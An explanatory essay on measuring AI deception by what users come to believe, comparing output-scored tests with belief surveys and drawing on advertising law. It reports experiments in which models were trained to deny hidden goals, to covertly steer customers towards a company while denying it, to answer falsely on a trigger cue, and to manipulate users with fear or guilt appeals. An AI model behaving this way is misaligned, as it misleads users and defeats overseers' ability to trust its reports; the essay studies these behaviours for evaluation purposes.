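# Measuring AI deception by what users come to believe

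## What a message says and what its audience comes to believe

Researchers use the term "AI deception" for cases in which an AI system, usually a chatbot or software agent built on a large language model, leads people to believe something false. They disagree about what else the term requires. Many tests for it compare a model's answers with the facts, or with other evidence of what the model treats as true. Because these output-scored tests don't measure what readers believe, they can miss people misled by true statements, and they count falsehoods that nobody believed. American courts have long faced the same problem with advertising, and they often use surveys in which an expert shows an advertisement to likely buyers and asks what they took it to mean.

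Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a certain supplement helps people sleep. The assistant correctly replies that people who took it in a trial slept 20 minutes longer than before, but leaves out that people who took a placebo slept 19 minutes longer. If the one-minute difference is due to chance and the supplement works no better than a placebo, a user who concludes that it works better is wrong, even though every sentence in the answer was true.

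### Three comparisons

A test could compare the assistant's statement with the facts, the statement with what the model holds true, or the user's belief with the facts. In ordinary conversation these comparisons tend to agree, but they can easily give different results, as two variations on the supplement case show.

Suppose the model learned about the trial from a garbled news report, and the assistant tells the user that people on the supplement slept 20 minutes longer than people on the dummy pill. This is an honest error, because the statement is false but the model holds it to be true. The user believes it. Now suppose a seller has instructed the assistant to push the product. Although the assistant has the trial report, it writes that the supplement doubles a night's sleep. The user is a pharmacist and believes none of it.

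| Case | Statement and facts | Statement and what the model holds true | User's belief and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Conflict | Agree | Conflict |
| Disbelieved lie | Conflict | Conflict | Agree |
| Misleading truth | Agree | Agree | Conflict |

Only the last column shows the harm in the original example. A possible alternative to it is to hold models to strict truthfulness and let users ask follow-up questions. Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a user could ask a truthful system whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. The philosopher Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), thinks this idea is useful but insufficient. People who read an advertisement or a political message often have no chance to ask anything. Users who do have the chance may not think of the right question. In the supplement example, the user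 would already have to know that a placebo group matters. A capable system might also discourage the question or give another answer that is true but misleading.

Comparing beliefs with the facts requires testing more than one person, because some users thought well of the supplement before they asked. Participants are randomly assigned, so chance alone decides which version of the message each one sees. A control group sees a version without the disputed feature, which here would be the same answer with the placebo figure put back. If false beliefs are more common among those who saw the original answer, by more than chance would explain, the omission caused the difference.

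### Detecting what a model holds false

Much recent work on detection makes the middle comparison, between a statement and what the model holds true. This comparison separates lies from mistakes, but it is difficult to make because someone has to establish what the model holds true.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes, which are classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They explicitly left deceptive intent and misleading but true statements out of this target. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the fact, such as the result of a search the model has just run. The model may change its answer when the researchers remove some pressure or incentive, in which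 case the answer it gives without the pressure counts as its belief. Or the model may have gone through training that it could not have done well on without learning the fact. A knowing falsehood can therefore be objectively true, because a misinformed model may contradict its own belief and happen to give the right answer.

Within those limits, the probes work well. In one experiment, two specially trained models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts gave no way to tell the models apart, but a probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

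A further experiment is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but only when its standing instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, but 2% of its denials when the instructions marked the user as being on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona in some sense does not believe it has the goal. They may well be right, but an unflagged denial could be either sincere or a lie the probe missed, and telling which requires some independent evidence of what the model believes.

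Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, had already warned about this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to the new identity so consistently that they thought it more natural to describe the instruction as changing its beliefs than as making it lie. They also gave Gemini a scenario from a standard honesty benchmark, in which it plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini assured the President that all was well, and added descriptions of its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze. The benchmark would score that as dishonest, but the researchers doubt that Gemini was trying to fool anyone, any more than a novelist is. They think it is promising to look for statements the model knows to be false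 instead of deceptive intent, because such statements are easier to elicit, but they expect most of the same labelling problems to return.

Asking the model to rate its own answers takes less work. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. Models often rated deceptive answers low for correctness but higher for defensibility. The correctness rating alone detected deceptive answers well. Its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, reached 0.99 when the researchers had instructed the model to give false answers and 0.89 when they had not. The method worked less well on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a morning timestamp, because those models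 rated their false answers as probably correct.

Asad and colleagues also showed people pairs of deceptive answers and asked which one they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of comparisons, people chose the answer with the higher defensibility rating. This measures how an audience responds, but it records only a preference between two answers, not what either one led anyone to believe.

The supplement answer should pass all of these detectors. It contains no sentence that the model believes is false, so a probe for knowing falsehoods has nothing to detect, and a model asked how likely the 20-minute figure is to be correct should rate it highly. The detectors measure what their designers intended, but a developer who reported their results as the rate at which a model deceives its users would be overstating what they show.

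### Whether deception requires intent

Some will object that the supplement answer is deceptive only if the assistant meant to mislead. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In one of the entry's examples, a woman mentions a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and her friend comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would call this inadvertent deception. Many others deny that one can deceive by accident, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

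People disagree about whether deception requires intent, but neither side requires a false statement. A person can deceive by staying silent, or by "paltering", which is making a true statement intended to imply a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that "deceive" is a success verb, meaning that nobody has been deceived unless someone ends up with a false belief. So those who insist on intent need evidence of what the audience came to believe, as well as evidence of intent.

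Many researchers have dropped the requirement for AI systems. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, do not require that a system literally have beliefs and goals, because it is hard to say whether any does and false beliefs do the same damage either way. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from the study of animal behaviour for a similar reason. Tarsney's account focuses most on the audience. It counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. These conditions are deliberately modest, so that researchers could put people in them and see what they conclude. A control group that reads the supplement answer with the placebo figure restored comes fairly close to meeting them.

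These definitions differ on honest errors. Tarsney's counts them as deception, since the garbled trial result misleads the user whatever the model treats as true. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, would exclude them. Their definition doesn't rely on intent either, but it requires that the false belief lead the user to act in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the system. They also require the pattern to recur before calling it deception rather than hallucination.

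On the other side, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares AI research with the over-eager attempts to teach apes language, and urges caution with the word "deception" unless an experiment can show that the system had accurate information and withheld it while misleading someone else. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program commits to trading and concealing it. A test that looked only at the outcome would classify this as deception, even though nothing in the program selected concealment for its effect on anyone.

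Ward and colleagues' test for intent, summarised in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the user was going to believe in the supplement whatever the assistant wrote. If the assistant would then have been as ready to include the placebo figure as to omit it, it left the figure out in order to produce the belief. If it would still have dropped the figure, perhaps because its training favoured short answers, the belief was a side effect. Shkolnikov proposes an easier comparison, which is to check whether a model favours falsehoods in general or only those that bring it an advantage. The same approach could be applied to omissions by varying the trial results. If an assistant drops the placebo figure just as often when the placebo group gained nothing, and the omission therefore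 does no harm, it looks careless. If it drops the figure mainly when the figure is damaging, the omission needs a different explanation. Even then, as Shkolnikov points out, the aim may have come from the prompt or from training rather than from the model itself.

Measuring readers' beliefs cannot by itself settle the dispute over intent, because a careless summariser and a scheming one can write the same sentence and mislead readers to the same degree. It does show how the sentence affects what readers believe. People arguing over intent take that effect for granted, and tests that score only the model's output do not measure it.

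### Literal falsity and implied claims

Advertising law has had to decide how much intent matters and how much the audience does. The main federal statute for suits between companies is section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which makes a business liable if it misrepresents the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of goods or services in commercial advertising or promotion. Consumers cannot sue under it, as Beebe (2018), in *False Advertising*, a chapter of a trademark casebook, explains, so the plaintiff is typically a competitor. Judge Scirica (1994), in *Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Company v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, writing for the federal appeals court known as the Third Circuit, listed what the plaintiff has to prove:

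1. The defendant made false or misleading statements about its own product or another's.
2. The statements actually deceived a substantial portion of the intended audience, or at least tended to.
3. The deception is material, meaning that it is likely to influence purchasing decisions.
4. The advertised goods travelled in interstate commerce.
5. The plaintiff is likely to suffer injury, such as lost sales or goodwill.

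How a plaintiff proves deception depends on the kind of falsity. If the claim is literally false, the court can grant relief without considering whether anyone was misled. Beebe's example is a commercial for Glad-Lock storage bags, in which an animated goldfish pleads for help as water drips quickly from an upturned Ziploc bag. In tests for Ziploc's maker, 37% of Ziploc bags did not leak at all, and the trial court found that only about 10% leaked as fast as the one on screen. It held the commercial literally false and banned it. Some courts also apply this rule to claims that are false "by necessary implication", meaning that the words or images lead the audience to one unavoidable conclusion.

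Any other claim is implied, meaning that the audience takes it from a message that does not state it outright. The plaintiff then needs evidence of what the audience understood. The case usually depends on a consumer survey, though courts sometimes refuse to consult one. Scirica, quoting an earlier case, wrote that a plaintiff "must show how consumers actually do react", so an argument about how they could react is not enough. The Federal Trade Commission, the government's enforcer, has an easier task because it may rely on its own judgment that an advertisement deceives.

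In that 1994 case, Rorer had advertised its product Maalox as "the strongest antacid there is". Liquid Maalox did neutralise more acid in a laboratory beaker than the plaintiff's product, Mylanta, but neither side's studies in people found a significant difference in relief. In the 1970s, the Food and Drug Administration had kept the beaker scores off product labels because it feared that buyers would mistake them for a measure of effectiveness. As with the supplement, a true number from a real test can lead people to a conclusion that the test does not support.

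The plaintiff also had unusually good evidence of intent. In a strategy document, Rorer planned to convince people that Maalox gave "superior relief", and a brand manager testified about the "halo effect" she wanted from the advertising. Scirica accepted this as evidence of an intent to mislead, but held that the plaintiff still had to prove that consumers were in fact misled. Another appeals court, the Second Circuit, presumes deception where a defendant has deliberately and egregiously set out to deceive the public. The Third Circuit did not decide whether to adopt that presumption, because it found Rorer's conduct regrettable but normal for the antacid trade.

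Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) report in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for federal judges, that sixty years ago it was still unsettled whether surveys were acceptable evidence in court. Critics objected to drawing conclusions from a sample and to admitting hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom by people whom the other side could not cross-examine. Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence resolved both objections by letting experts rely on the kind of data that experts in their field reasonably rely on, so the argument is now about whether the survey's methods are sound. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to scientific evidence generally in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993.

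The alternative to a survey, relying on individual witnesses, was never very attractive. The party chooses its own witnesses, need not disclose how, and has discussed the case with them before they testify. A survey expert has to explain how the participants were selected and ask them all the same questions. Diamond and colleagues stress that the opposing side can then examine every question and answer for bias.

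## Choosing which belief to measure and how to score it

To find out whether the supplement answer misled people, a researcher can ask them about at least four different things.

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Takeaway | Ask what the answer said or suggested about the supplement |
| Belief held afterwards | Ask whether the supplement works better than a placebo |
| Belief change | Ask that question before and after, or compare with people who saw a different answer |
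| Effect on a decision | See whether people who read the answer are more likely to buy |

These measures can give very different results for the same person. The pharmacist who read that the supplement doubles a night's sleep would accurately report that claim as the takeaway but not believe it. A user who has trusted the supplement for years would hold the false belief afterwards, but the assistant did not cause it. Another user might become slightly more hopeful about the supplement and still not buy it.

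### What advertising surveys ask

Advertising surveys often measure only the message consumers take from an ad. In *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Laboratories* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 1999), Abbott had put a blue flag reading "1st Choice of Doctors" on its infant formula, Similac, and its main competitor, Mead Johnson, sued. The judge found the phrase ambiguous and required Mead Johnson to show what message consumers received from the flag, and then that this message was false or misleading.

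For the first step, Ivan Ross, an expert hired by Mead Johnson's lawyers, surveyed women in shopping malls in 16 cities who had recently bought formula or planned to. Interviewers pointed to the flag and asked what it communicated. Ross first counted 52.6% of the answers as claims of superiority, then cut this to 41.3% by removing those that mentioned only doctors' preferences. He also asked what share of doctors would have to name Similac for the statement to be true, and 84% of the women said more than half. For the second step, Ross surveyed physicians by telephone and found that 64% had no preference between the two leading brands, 25% preferred Similac and 10% preferred Mead Johnson's Enfamil. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which an appeals court reversed in 2000.

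Ross did not ask the women whether they believed that most doctors preferred Similac. A mother could have told the interviewer that the label claimed doctors' backing while dismissing the claim as marketing. This may not matter much to a court, since the law holds advertisers responsible for the messages they send, and a question about the label at least gets an answer about the label. But a takeaway is weaker evidence of deception than a belief, because counting takeaways includes people who understood a false message and rejected it. It can also miss people who were deceived. Someone who read the supplement answer could correctly report that it mentioned only a 20-minute improvement and still believe that the supplement works.

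A study can record both what people believe and what they think the AI said. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate 24 statements on a slider, read an AI response to each one, and rate the statement again. Participants also said which side they thought the response had taken, and in 9.8% of trials they got this wrong. In 19.3% of trials, people moved away from the AI's actual position. That figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers rescored the trials by the position people thought the AI had taken, so misreadings explain part of the movement. If the researchers hadn't asked which side people thought the AI had taken, they would have mistaken some of this confusion for resistance.

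### Beliefs that have other causes

Measuring belief alone has the opposite problem. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Papa John's had run it alongside advertisements saying that its sauce came from fresh-packed tomatoes and its dough was never frozen. Both claims were true, but Pizza Hut presented evidence that these things made no demonstrable difference to the pizza, and the court accepted that the jury could find the advertisements misleading.

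Papa John's market research had found that 48% of respondents believed it had better ingredients than other national chains. Pizza Hut relied on this figure, but the court gave it no weight because the study did not show whether people got the belief from the advertisements, eating the pizza, or both. A survey of what chatbot users believe about supplements would have the same flaw unless it included a control group or also asked users what they believed before they used the chatbot.

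### Whether the belief affects a decision

Pizza Hut lost because it had no good evidence of materiality. The Federal Trade Commission applies a similar test, which it set out in a policy statement (FTC, 1983) and repeated in the Federal Register (2016).

The FTC often presumes that a claim is material, including when an advertiser states it outright or when it significantly involves health or safety, as the supplement claim would. It also infers materiality if a seller intended to make an implied claim. The Fifth Circuit declined to make that inference in a case against Papa John's, holding that what executives wanted people to believe was not evidence that this belief led anyone to buy a pizza. Where no presumption applies, the FTC accepts as evidence of materiality a reliable consumer survey, credible testimony, or the fact that products with the advertised feature cost more than comparable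 products without it.

IMS's *Best Practices for Materiality Surveys in False or Deceptive Advertising Cases* (2025), an article from a firm that sells such surveys, lists six ways to measure materiality. Researchers can compare how likely people are to buy with and without the disputed claim. They can ask people directly how the claim would affect them, or whether they would pay more because of it. They can also count how often people mention the claim among their reasons for buying, have them rate the importance of each product feature, or run a conjoint survey, in which people weigh features against each other. If the same survey also measures takeaways, the materiality questions may have to come after the takeaway questions so that they don't draw attention to the disputed claim.

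Comparing groups seems clearly the best of these methods for studying AI systems. The others rely on people to say what would influence them, but someone who rates clinical evidence as very important may buy whatever is cheapest. An experiment could also give each participant a few dollars to keep or spend on the supplement. If more of those who read the misleading answer bought the supplement, the answer affected a real decision.

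### A score for belief change

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored AI conversations by the change in the listener's beliefs. They generated about 24,000 dialogues in which one language model talked to another in one of four tasks. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist tried to change a patient's habits, a charity worker asked a donor to give up part of a $2 bonus, and two negotiators divided books, hats and balls. The house task involved five facts, such as whether the house had a garage and whether the neighbourhood was quiet. At each turn, another model estimated what the listener believed about each fact.

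From these estimates the researchers calculated two scores. They took deceptive regret from earlier work, and belief misalignment was their own proposal:

Deceptive regret = (1/n) × the sum of ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖₁ for t = 1 to n

Belief misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)

Here n is the number of things the potential deceiver said. The list b₀ contains the listener's beliefs before the first of them, bₜ the beliefs just after the t-th, and bₙ the beliefs after the last. The list φ (phi) records the truth, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. The double bars with a small 1 mean the distance between two lists, found by adding up the size of the difference on each statement.

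Suppose there are two facts, the first false and the second true, so φ is (0, 1). The listener starts out undecided, at (0.5, 0.5), and after four utterances is at (0.9, 0.6). The listener's distance from the truth rises from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so belief misalignment is (1.3 − 1.0)/4 = 0.075. The positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

Deceptive regret does not depend on what is true. If the listener's beliefs moved steadily, it is (0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.125. It would still be 0.125 if the listener had ended at (0.1, 0.6), which is much closer to the truth, but belief misalignment would then be −0.125. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a seller tells the buyer only the truth and corrects all the buyer's mistakes. Deceptive regret is 2, which is high for that task, while belief misalignment is −0.67.

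Dividing by n turns the result into an average per utterance. The same damage spread over twice as many utterances would score half as much, although the listener would be no better off. The undivided total is a better measure of the harm done by a whole conversation.

To see how well each score matched human judgment, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with these ratings (0.788), followed by deceptive regret (0.738). Three measures that scored the AI's output correlated less strongly: the share of utterances that a judging model called deceptive (0.672), the share it called false (0.609), and its average rating of how deceptive the utterances were (0.584).

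An extra example about a laptop suggests why. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the sales agent praises a "vibrant, responsive panel", and it answers questions about weight and battery life similarly. The output-scored measures detect nothing wrong, but the customer ends up falsely believing that the laptop is light, has a long battery life and has a touchscreen.

Finally, the researchers used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task, and its average misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They report this as a 77.6% reduction in deception. Success at the task also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40.

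### How far to trust the score

Measuring how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth before and after a conversation is a good idea, but the evidence for this version of it is weaker than the correlations suggest. The listener in the study was a language model, not a person, and the model that guessed its beliefs already knew the true facts. Whether simulated listeners react as people do is a separate question. The human raters judged how deceptive a conversation was but did not report their own beliefs. Their ratings can show that the score agrees with what people call deceptive, which is useful, but not that it tracks what people come to believe.

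The lead over deceptive regret is also small. If each of the 60 dialogues counts as one independent data point, a correlation of 0.788 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes deceptive regret's 0.738. Comparing the scores on the same dialogues should narrow the uncertainty somewhat, but it is still striking that a score calculated without reference to the truth did almost as well.

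A more basic problem is that gains on one fact can cancel losses on another. Suppose the listener in the example above had ended at (0.9, 0.9). The distance from the truth would be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, the same as at the start, so belief misalignment would be zero. If the supplement is safe but doesn't work, an assistant could convince users that it is both safe and effective without being penalized. The simplest remedy is to report each fact separately. If a single number is necessary, the facts that matter most to the decision should count for more, and a materiality survey could help identify them.

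One of the published examples shows why the breakdown matters. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues report a positive score of 0.25 and explain that this omission led the donor to think the charity had helped 100 children. But in the beliefs they list, the donor already thought this before the conversation. The two beliefs that became false during the conversation were that the charity had high administrative costs and that it was not planning a community kitchen in Kenya. Both made the charity look worse than it was, and the second is strange because the conversation was almost entirely about the kitchen.

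The laptop example similarly mixes up belief held and belief change. The researchers give its score as 0.6, which matches the share of facts the customer had wrong at the end (three out of five). The agent made seven utterances, so the formula could give at most 3/7, or about 0.43, before any rescaling, and would reach that only if the customer had started out right about everything.

Rescaling also makes the averages hard to interpret. The reported scores run from 0 to 1, but the raw scores can be negative. Abdulhai and colleagues say the raw scores for the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If they stretched that range evenly, a conversation that didn't change the listener's beliefs would score about 0.67. If they used the formula's theoretical range, it would score 0.5. The average for the house task was 0.42, so in either case listeners ended up closer to the truth on average.

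This also affects the training result, a 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage makes sense only if zero means no deception, but here zero means something like the most informative conversation in the set. The training very probably made the model more informative, at least as measured by the beliefs of the simulated listener, which set the penalty. But the starting score of 0.49 was below both possible no-change points, so it is unclear whether there was much net deception to remove.

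The headline finding that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns seems to be based on the judging model's labels rather than on beliefs. The figure matches the share of utterances that the judging model called deceptive, averaged across the four tasks.

### False trust

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they think an AI's answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from an AI model. Every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment. The researchers defined false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judged to be right.

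They assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows what false trust would be if the model were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust (model 50% right) | False trust (model 90% right) |
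|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 8.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 7.9% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 7.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 7.1% |

False trust depends heavily on how accurate the model is. With arguments on both sides, it drops from 41% to 7% even though people get no better at spotting mistakes. This benefits users, because fewer of the answers they accept are wrong. But the share of wrong answers accepted is a better measure for comparing how persuasive two models' errors are, since the more accurate model would have lower false trust even if people accepted every mistake it made.

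The choice also changes the study's conclusion. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with an answer alone, but by their own formula, every kind of explanation reduced it. One-sided explanations raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 54.2% to 58.0%, but they raised acceptance of right answers by more, so false trust fell. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the rise in wrong answers accepted is about four judgments, which could easily be due to chance.

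False trust would not detect the supplement answer under any of these conditions, because a user who judged that answer correct would be right. A researcher has to ask users directly what they infer from it.

### How firmly people believe

A yes-or-no question also misses changes in confidence. Wu and colleagues measured these by moving their slider's midpoint to zero, so that beliefs ran from −50 (certainly false) to +50 (certainly true). They recorded a belief switch if the rating changed sign. Belief shift measures distance instead:

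Belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Here a is +1 if the AI took the statement to be true and −1 if it took it to be false, so a positive shift means the user moved towards the AI's position. If a user thinks it 55% likely that the supplement works, and an AI that endorses it raises this to 95%, the shift is 40 points but there is no switch. A move from 49% to 51% counts as a switch even though the shift is only 2 points.

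In the experiment, people changed sides to agree with the AI in 21.0% of trials. In another 28.7% they already agreed and became more certain, and in 9.0% they disagreed and became less certain without changing sides. Counting only switches would therefore have missed well over half of the trials in which people moved towards the AI. It would also have hidden an effect of tone, because highly confident responses moved people further than hesitant ones (13.2 points on average, compared with 10.6) but did not make them significantly more likely to switch.

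Belief shift measures influence, and influence is deception only if it leads people away from the truth. In the part of the study about factual claims, the AI was always right, so people who moved towards its position became better informed. To measure deception, a researcher would have to let *a* stand for the truth instead of the AI's position, and look for negative shifts.

A study that records confidence also has to decide how to penalise errors. Belief misalignment uses the plain distance between belief and truth, which can reward an AI for making people overconfident. Suppose each of a large set of claims has a 70% chance of being true given the evidence. A sensible listener would be 70% confident in each, and their average distance from the truth would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A listener whom an AI had persuaded to be certain of every claim would be right about 70% of them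 and completely wrong about the rest, for an average distance of only 0.30. Squaring each difference before averaging fixes this, giving 0.21 for the sensible listener and 0.30 for the certain one. The choice matters a great deal for health advice, where the evidence is often suggestive but not conclusive, and hardly at all for a question like whether a house has a garage.

### Where no agreed truth exists

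Some beliefs cannot be scored against the truth because there is no agreed answer. The other half of Wu and colleagues' experiment used opinions from a Reddit debating forum, with the AI arguing for or against each one. People moved 10.9 points towards the AI's side on average. This shows that the AI influenced them, but does not show whether it deceived them.

Courts and regulators often decline to judge such claims. The Fifth Circuit held that Papa John's slogan was opinion on its own, because nobody can measure whether one pizza is "better" than another. It became a factual claim only alongside advertisements that gave specific reasons, such as fresh dough. The FTC generally does not bring cases over claims about taste or smell, or over opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. It may still act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion, or if the opinion misrepresents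 the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion.

Evaluators can often find a related question that does have an answer. In the infant formula case, companies had spent years trying to prove that one brand was clinically better, and none had succeeded. The U.S. District Court did not need to decide whether one was better, because it could check whether most doctors preferred Similac. Someone testing an AI system could likewise ask what the supplement trial found instead of whether the supplement is worth taking. Another substitute for the truth is the opinion people reach under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions.

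If an assistant calls one brand of supplement the nicest-tasting, researchers have no fact to score that claim against. But they could still ask users whether they think the assistant compared several brands, and whether they think a seller paid for the recommendation.

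## Whether scoring the output predicts what people believe

Tests that score a model's output would still be a good guide to deception if the answers they flagged were usually the ones that misled people. The supplement answer shows that these tests can fail. To find out how often they do, researchers have to score what a model wrote and also measure its effect on the people who read it. Three research teams did both in work published in 2026, with just over 15,000 participants in total.

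### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest of these projects, with nine experiments on public policy, finance and health involving 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated their view again. In finance they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two supplements.

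About two-thirds of the participants learned about the topic by chatting with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group turned over six information cards that were also slanted towards one side.

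People who started opposed to the goal counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. People who already leaned towards it, or sat exactly at 50, counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives the share who did each, calculated from the published counts. The odds ratio compares explicit steering with the cards. The odds are the number of people who moved divided by the number who did not.

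| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Policy, changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Finance, changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
| Health, changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

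In finance, the share of people who strengthened their view rose about threefold, from 17% to 49%. The corresponding odds ratio is 4.76, which is easy to misread as "nearly five times as likely".

The researchers scored the output by having another language model check each response in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and maligning an out-group. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions changed people's views at almost the same rate, and neither difference in these rates was statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well the manipulation works.

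That conclusion is limited because they counted tactics only in public policy, where they had checked the judge's accuracy. In finance and health, explicit steering had a larger effect than non-explicit steering on three of the four belief measures, including a 14-point difference for changing sides in health. The instruction to manipulate probably also produced more tactics in those domains, in which case more manipulative output went with more belief change in two of the three domains. The headline finding comes from public policy, the only domain where that instruction made no detectable difference to beliefs.

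The researchers also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. A model may appeal to fear only after someone has resisted its other arguments, so these results don't show that appealing to fear backfires. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to find out.

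The count of tactics is unreliable. The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. When experts labelled some of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below 0. If people cannot agree on whether a response appeals to guilt, a count of such appeals is unlikely to predict much.

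### What the slanted cards do to the results

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but explicit steering strengthened the views of 59% of people in health and only 49% in finance. The odds ratio is lower in health mainly because the cards there worked much better, strengthening the views of 58% of people, compared with 17% in finance. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference between domains.

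Slanted cards are a sensible comparison for a company that wants to know whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a one-sided brochure. The comparison is less suited to counting the people a chatbot misled, because it subtracts any false impression the brochure would also have created. Under non-explicit steering in health, the AI strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, but that doesn't show the conversations were harmless.

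The study also let people act by donating part of a bonus of about $3 to a civic group, staking an extra $1 on their investment strategy, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only afterwards. Only the investment task showed a significant effect on spending, with 62% and 60% of the AI groups staking money compared with 52% of the card group. This result is hard to interpret because people staked the money on whatever strategy they had chosen, even if the AI had argued against it. Chatting may just have made them more confident. In the public policy task, 15% of each AI group donated compared with 12% of the card group, a difference that chance could explain. The AI groups were more willing to sign a petition, which was free, at about 40% compared with 34%.

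Each of the four outcomes also differed significantly between at least two countries in each of the three domains. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and spend money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

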